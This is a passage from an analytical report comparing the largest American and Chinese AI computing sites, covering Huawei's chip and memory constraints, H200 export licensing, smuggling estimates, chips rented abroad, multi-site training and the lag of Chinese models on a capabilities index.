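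The larger factor is IT power, which mostly reflects how many chips a site has. China has plenty of electricity. At Ulanqab's efficiency, a site matching Colossus 2 today would need about 2.6 GW of IT power, or 3.4 GW with cooling, which is a small fraction of what China's planned power plants would add each year. But it would also need 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

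The extra power that inefficient chips use is not very expensive, either. If Horinger were as efficient as Colossus 2, it would need only 69 MW for the same computing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running the other 101 MW all year would cost about $88 million, or 1.4% of the site's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion. People who expected China to keep pace were right that it could afford to waste power, but this did not make its largest sites competitive, because China was short of chips.

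Efficiency will probably matter more by 2028. Epoch AI's projections imply that Horinger's next building, with Ascend 950DTs, will provide only about 270 H100e per megawatt. The newest buildings at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should provide about 2,400 by then, nine times as much. A Chinese site using only 950DTs would need over 16 GW of IT power to match Fairwater's planned 4.5 million H100e, and that much power would be hard to deliver to one campus even in China. The 950DT can do 4-bit arithmetic, which isn't counted in H100e, so the decline in efficiency is smaller for work that uses it.

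### Huawei's chips: too few or too spread out?

Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle, the largest American site at the time, had 686,000 H100e. If one owner had put every 910C in one place, as in Nesov's calculation, China would have matched New Carlisle. But Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has only 11% of these chips. Ulanqab has another 18% if its chips are 910Cs, which leaves more than 70% elsewhere.

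American chips were even more spread out, however. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. The world had roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so those shares give the United States about 16 million and China 2.2 million. New Carlisle then had 3% of the American total, while Ulanqab had 5.6% of the Chinese total:

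7.2 × (3.0% ÷ 5.6%) ≈ 3.8

This matches the gap ratio in late December 2025. The American site was larger because the United States had about seven times as many chips (measured in H100e), though China made up some of the difference by having a larger share of its chips at its largest site. That share fell during 2026 because China's total kept growing while its largest known site did not, which probably explains part of the year's increase in the gap ratio.

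Production estimates show China's chip shortage more directly. At Epoch AI's estimated rates for 2026, Nvidia would take a little over three weeks to produce as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 has, while Huawei would take 20 months.

Huawei's chips are spread across many sites instead of being gathered in one large cluster, for several reasons. Huawei sells to many customers, and most of them need chips to serve users (inference), which they can do from many smaller sites. Government policy encourages this use. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use domestic chips first for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

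Developers also have less reason to build a giant training cluster from chips that are hard to train on. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Until late 2026, clusters of more than 384 chips also had to rely on Huawei's slower links.

Local government projects spread chips out further. Under the plans for restricted Nvidia chips in western China, which Quartz also described, all but the largest of the 39 sites would have averaged only about 900 chips each. Nobody has published a full list of Huawei's buyers, so it is hard to say which of these reasons matters most.

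### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap. The study compares 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The average Huawei chip provides about 0.6 H100e and the average Nvidia chip 3.9, so Huawei's total of 880,000 H100e is slightly under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of the study's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

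Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have Chinese-made HBM. The rest will use slower memory or foreign HBM. At 0.5 H100e each, those 240,000 chips equal 120,000 H100e, so a full year of China's own HBM would be enough for roughly one site the size of Ulanqab.

Both of the largest known Huawei-based sites probably depend on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stockpile in 2026. After that, its production of training chips will depend on how fast CXMT, China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory, can expand and how much memory smugglers can bring in.

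The study uses estimates from SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase the silicon wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers compete for it. With no foreign memory at all, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei would be:

| Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
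|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing capacity per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing capacity | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory shortage eases quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still makes only about 1% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China supplied that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, its share would reach only 11%. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

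Huawei's chips improve slowly because SMIC, which makes their processor dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei can compensate by using more silicon per chip, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of dies the size of a phone processor work, only 12% of dies six times as large will work at the same defect rate. This is probably why Huawei made the Ascend 950's dies about 40% smaller than the 910C's, even though it needed more computing power from each chip.

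Some of the study's inputs are weak. Its estimate of smuggled HBM is based on unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung parts, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. Huawei has also accelerated its plans. The first version of the study had performance quadrupling over two generations, but Somala and Bye report a sevenfold target, partly from better low-precision arithmetic. They still expect Huawei to be around four years behind in 2030. The higher target makes little difference because Huawei starts with a 25-fold disadvantage and Nvidia is improving too.

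Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory bandwidth. By that measure, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would go from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth matters a lot for serving users, so the shortage will probably hurt Chinese inference less than it hurts training.

### How much each side can spend

American companies have much more money for data centers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon alone planned to spend $255 billion in 2025. China reportedly plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan (roughly $295 billion) in computing infrastructure over five years, or $59 billion a year, though private companies may spend a lot on top of that. American companies also earn more from AI. China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

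Ownership of AI computing capacity in the United States is also concentrated in companies that can afford giant sites. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

It is unclear whether China can build sites more cheaply. Epoch AI's cost estimates for Colossus 2, Horinger and Ulanqab all come to about $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch applies one standard rate. At that rate, $59 billion would pay for about 1.6 GW of IT power. Filling that capacity with 910Cs would take 865,000 H100e of chips, almost exactly Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so a bigger budget would not have bought many more domestic chips.

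Prices also suggest that Chinese companies ran out of chips before they ran out of money. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200s sold for more than six million yuan in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Nvidia had reportedly offered H200s to Chinese customers for $27,000 each, according to the Institute for Progress.

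ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allow. At list price, these orders total more than $35 billion, about what Colossus 2 had cost by August. Together, Chinese companies could evidently raise enough money for a site of that size, though one company might struggle to do it alone.

### H200 sales after December 2025

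From December 2025 the US government let Chinese companies buy better chips. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so a large shipment could quickly have produced the largest AI cluster in China yet. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

President Trump announced on December 8 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January the government began reviewing license applications case by case, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) explains. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips.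 The chips also had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

In late February an export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the US had approved a large number for sale, but Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

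By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It had restricted imports of the weaker H20 after the US lifted its ban in July 2025, and wanted companies to depend less on American technology. Its planning agency had to approve each H200 purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer of 2026. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them.

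The number of chips shrank at each stage:

| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell | 3.4 million (Nvidia and AMD) | By May 2026 |
| US government approved | Over 879,000 (Nvidia and AMD) | December 2025–May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| Total that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 H200s each | By November 2026 |

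The figures for applications and approvals come from records that a House committee released, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list all the approved chips as not yet shipped. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD.

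Nvidia's accounts suggest somewhat larger deliveries than these reports. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s. Some may still be in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that these shipments had stopped. She did not say why or whether they would resume.

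No public evidence shows that H200s have filled a large site. A delivery of 10,000 equals about 8% of Ulanqab's capacity and less than 1% of Colossus 2's. Even if one company had received all 89,000 and installed them at one site, that site would be only slightly larger than Horinger.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably brought far more computing capacity into China than licensed H200 sales have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled total in two ways. One starts with criminal cases and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains. These add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, much of it unproven. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by how much each sells, which gives 700,000. Combining the two gives an overall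 median of 660,000 H100e.

The biggest unknown is what share of the diverted chips investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's median guess is about a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Trade records offer some independent support. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

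Amodei doubted that smugglers could hide ten billion dollars of trade. In the two largest cases in Epoch AI's data, the hardware cost roughly $17,000 per H100e. At that price, the median estimate of smuggled hardware would come to about $11 billion over two years, so smuggling was probably larger than Amodei expected.

He may still have been right that smuggling couldn't supply the largest clusters. Resellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and journalists documented an unusually large one for 2,400 H100s. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of a much bigger scheme, which Epoch AI estimates at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, enough for a site larger than Ulanqab. But the servers allegedly went through a network of brokers, and the indictment specifically traces only about a fifth of them, by value, to China. Nothing published shows that a single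 buyer received them all.

In November 2026 the US government tightened its export rules, which could make smuggling harder. Exporters now need licenses to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with US headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to accept advanced designs from unapproved customers, which could help stop proxies like the one that ordered dies from TSMC for Huawei. It also restricts renting chips abroad. The rule took effect on November 19, too late to have affected the size of any site so far.

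### What export controls explain

Export controls clearly account for much of the difference in chips. Without them, Chinese companies could buy Blackwell chips, and Huawei could use TSMC's factories and Korean memory. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) credited controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM with preventing SMIC and CXMT from making key components at scale. The committee was arguing against H200 sales, so it had a reason to emphasize the controls' success. But Epoch AI, in a more detailed study, also finds that the controls limit both the number and the quality of Huawei's chips.

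Their effect on the largest site is harder to measure. Each row below changes one thing about the Chinese site and compares it with Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e:

| Change | Chinese site (H100e) | Gap ratio | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 123,000 | 12.0 | — |
| Ulanqab gets a tenth of the H200s in Hong Kong | 183,000 | 8.1 | Chinese import policy |
| Ulanqab uses B200s on the same power | 267,000 | 5.5 | US export controls |
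| One site gets all the H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 2.5 | Chinese import policy, many buyers |
| One site gets all 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 690,000 | 2.1 | Many buyers |

Replacing Ulanqab's chips with B200s would cut the ratio by more than half. The controls probably had a larger effect than this, because a company that could buy B200s freely might have built a larger site. It might also have competed with American companies for Nvidia's limited supply, which would have made the American record smaller.

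But the controls can't explain the whole gap. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of spending, American companies would have bought four times as much capacity as Chinese companies in 2025 even if both had paid the same prices for the same chips. The controls caused some of the difference in spending, since Chinese companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. The large RTX Pro orders suggest that Chinese companies would have spent considerably more without the controls.

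It is also unclear from the history how much the export controls widened the gap. China's share of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data fell by more than half after early 2022, which fits with the main controls starting that October, but American companies also greatly increased their AI spending in those years. The gap in chip performance is older than the controls and was smaller in 2025 than in 2018, so the controls did not create it, though they are now an important reason for its growth.

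Chinese policy explains part of the 2026 gap. Beijing did not let in hundreds of thousands of chips that the US government had approved. If Beijing had let them in, a Chinese company could probably have built a site somewhat larger than Ulanqab. The refusal was partly a response to the earlier controls, which had shown how quickly Washington could cut off supplies. The controls therefore account for more of the 2026 gap if the refusal is counted as one of their effects rather than as an independent decision.

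## Whether the largest single site is the right comparison

Both forecasts use a country's largest site as a guide to what its AI developers can do. A third view is that the largest site is a poor guide. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, developers can spread training over several sites, and even the biggest sites run many jobs for several customers. Chinese models have also stayed closer to American ones than one would expect from a gap ratio of 12.

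### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

According to Epoch AI, the DayOne Nusajaya data center in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than twice the capacity of VNET's campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) now puts it at 584,000 H100e and 473 MW of IT power, with a mix of Nvidia H100s and B300s. The newest satellite image behind that estimate dates from March, so the growth since then is probably based on expected opening dates. If Nusajaya counted as a Chinese site, the gap ratio would have been 1.7 instead of 3.8 in January, and 2.5 instead of 12 at the end of November.

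Whether this site should count depends on who uses it, and Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The landlord is DayOne, which was the international business of the Chinese data center company GDS until 2025. DayOne (2026) announced on October 5 that it had filed to sell shares to the public. 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) reports that one unnamed customer supplied nearly 70% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026, and that The Information identified this customer as ByteDance. Oracle supplied about 15% in the first half of 2026, according to 杨's *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (2026).

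These shares are for the whole company, which operates in ten markets, but the smaller customers could not fill Nusajaya. DayOne had 962 MW in service in September 2026. If revenue is roughly proportional to capacity, customers other than ByteDance and Oracle use about 144 MW. Even if all of that were at Nusajaya, ByteDance and Oracle would have about 330 of the site's 473 MW. Oracle may rent some of its share to ByteDance, since ChinaTalk describes a joint ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor as the biggest variable in its estimate of Chinese rental.

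ByteDance is therefore probably the main user, but it may not be training many models there. By September it had booked 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, and 杨 reports that this capacity is for video and e-commerce. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Estimates of how much computing Chinese companies rent vary widely. ChinaTalk's median is 1.03 million H100e, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Rented chips thus make up more than a third of its 2.8 million total for China. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese developers need, reached the same total, though its author warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

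King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead calculated upper and lower limits on how much Chinese companies could be renting. About 20 million H100e of AI chips were sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, and subtracting what leading American developers use leaves 11 million. A further adjustment gave an upper limit of 9 million. Adding up reported deals gave a lower limit of 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that. In one large deal, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 37,500 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

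ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could do large training runs on chips rented abroad, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader disagreed, and seems to be right. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the site, and the developer only has to send training data and instructions. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

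American developers use foreign sites too, so counting capacity by user would add to both countries' totals. Epoch AI projected in June that OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would have 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028.

### The new rules on remote access

Access to rented chips also depends on American permission. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The January rule in the Federal Register (2026) required customer screening only for chips sold to China under license. The House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

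The rule that took effect on November 19 covers chips anywhere in the world. As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export rules use. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is:

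12 million ÷ 790 million × 50,000 ≈ 760 H100s

That is far below the size of any site in this comparison. The threshold applies to linked data centers as a whole, so operators can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among several connected sites. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. American companies are exempt from licensing for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, but that exemption alone does not let them serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

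The rule also exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If ByteDance's 838 MW really serves video and e-commerce, the company may be able to keep much of that capacity, though not for training language models.

On November 24 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied Chinese customers with computing power from Southeast Asian sites, and the government suspects it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data center project who said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, but a property consultant in Johor also expected projects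 that rely on Chinese customers to have trouble raising money.

### Training across several sites

A developer without one giant site could connect several smaller ones. The usual method is to put a copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different data. At every step, each site calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. The sites then exchange and average these adjustments, so that all the copies stay identical. The time this takes is roughly:

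Exchange time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

If a model has a trillion parameters and each exchange sends 16 bits per parameter, an exchange takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit a second. That could be as long as the calculation, so the chips would be idle much of the time unless they could compute and exchange data at the same time.

The distance between sites matters less than how much data the link between them can carry per second. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fiber, which is negligible in a training step that lasts several seconds. This delay would matter if developers divided a single copy of the model between sites, because the chips would then have to exchange data many times within each step. Developers therefore try to keep that traffic inside one site.

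Developers can also reduce traffic between sites by compressing the adjustments to the model, or by letting each site take many steps before an exchange. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so it may learn less from the same amount of computing. A failure at one site can hold up the others.

China's Future Network Test Facility, a research network that began operating in December 2025, connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fiber. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post that relays press reports, the connected data centers are 98% as efficient as a single one. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, said that each step in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. At those speeds, 500,000 steps would take about 93 days with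 the network and more than 200 without it.

The network's other published test gives a rough check. It transferred 72 terabytes of telescope data in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits a second. At that speed, exchanging 16-bit adjustments for a model with 200 billion parameters would take 32 seconds, twice as long as the whole training step supposedly takes. The training test must have used faster links or sent less data.

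Introl does not report how many chips took part, which makes the 98% figure hard to interpret. For a given amount of data per step, larger sites finish their calculations sooner, so the exchange between sites takes up a larger share of each step. A result from a few thousand chips would not show that the network could connect sites the size of Ulanqab efficiently.

American companies can link much larger sites. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin had a combined 1,215,000 H100e in mid-June 2026, slightly more than Colossus 2 had until late November. If linked sites counted as one, Microsoft would have held the record for most of that time. But the sites being linked does not by itself prove that Microsoft can train a leading model efficiently across both at once.

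Linking sites therefore would not necessarily help China catch up. Ulanqab and Horinger together have about 204,000 H100e, a sixth of the Fairwater pair's total, and they probably serve different companies. If each country could link all its chips without losing efficiency, the gap ratio would equal the ratio of national capacities, which was about 7 at the end of 2025. That is higher than the gap ratio at the time, 3.8, but lower than the current ratio of 12.

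### How much computing one developer has

The largest site may also serve more than one developer. Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft share the Fairwater sites. The largest site that Epoch AI lists with only one user is OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. Its capacity of 1,019,000 H100e is 8.3 times Ulanqab's. Some Chinese sites also have several users, so counting only single-user sites could change either side of the ratio.

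Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) together had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, including what they used to serve customers. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and models for images, video or science. But the leading developers' share is growing. OpenAI's computing capacity rose about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

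A developer's total capacity is a better guide to what it can do than the size of any one site, because the developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve its users. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of data center power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. That was 3.6 times the capacity of the largest American site at the time. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100e, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000.

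For Chinese developers, only rough totals are possible. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 16,000 Huawei chips would equal 62,000 H100e if every Hopper chip were as fast as an H100 and every Huawei chip were a 910C. On those assumptions, OpenAI would have had 27 times as much. The ratio would be higher if many of the Hopper chips were H20s, but lower if DeepSeek had unreported chips.

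ByteDance has far more. Suppose it had a fifth of the 2 million or so H100e that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China, in line with its share of the country's data center capacity, and was the only user of Nusajaya. Its total in January 2026 would then have been:

400,000 + 280,000 = 680,000 H100e

OpenAI had 2.5 times as much capacity as the total counted for ByteDance, which leaves out chips ByteDance rents elsewhere but includes capacity it uses for its video apps and other services. The gap has probably grown since then, because Epoch AI expected OpenAI's capacity to roughly quadruple during 2026, while Nusajaya's only doubled.

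### When a site is too small for a training run

The size of the largest site limits a developer directly only when a training run is too big for it. Epoch AI has speculative estimates of the computation behind two large models of 2025: 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. If a whole site worked on one run at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, with no interruptions, the runs would take:

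| Training run | Operations | Days at Ulanqab | Days at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 | 6.6 |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 396 | 33 |

Calculations with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long, and Huawei chips would probably lose more time to failures. Even so, Ulanqab has many times the capacity needed for a run like Qwen3-Max's. The size of China's largest site therefore did not keep Alibaba from using more computation. A shortage of chips that Alibaba could spare for training is a more likely reason.

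The size of a site matters more for newer models. The last row represents a training run roughly five times the size of Grok 4's, which is about one year of growth at the usual rate. Such a run would take about a month at Colossus 2 but more than a year at Ulanqab. A Chinese developer would have to train a smaller model, rent chips abroad or link several sites.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one measure of how capable a model is. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, ranging from four to 14.

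Seven months of growth in training computation can be converted into a ratio:

5^(7/12) ≈ 2.6

If additional computation were the only source of progress, a seven-month lag would correspond to a 2.6-fold difference in training computation. The ratio between the largest American and Chinese sites was higher than that throughout the second half of 2025. But better training methods also improve models, so if Chinese developers adopt new methods as quickly as American developers do, they could have much less than 1/2.6 of the computation and still be only seven months behind.

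The short lag shows that Chinese developers did not need a site as large as the American record to make strong models, but not that computing capacity is unimportant. Developers who are behind can learn from published research and train on the answers of better models, which costs less than discovering the same methods themselves. Chinese developers also trained some models on rented chips outside China, so the quality of those models is not evidence that Chinese sites are large enough. The index compares only the best models and does not measure how many users a developer can serve, which Lennart Heim of RAND expected China's chip shortage to affect immediately.

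Epoch AI's average is also a poor guide to the gap's effect in 2026, because it uses scores only up to December 2025, when the ratio between the largest sites was still below 4. By then, Chinese models were already further behind than usual. The best Chinese score in the data was 145.3, for Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 146.8, so the lag was at least eight months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. These differences are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2. Scores for models trained in 2026, when the ratio tripled, would better test whether larger American sites put Chinese developers further behind.
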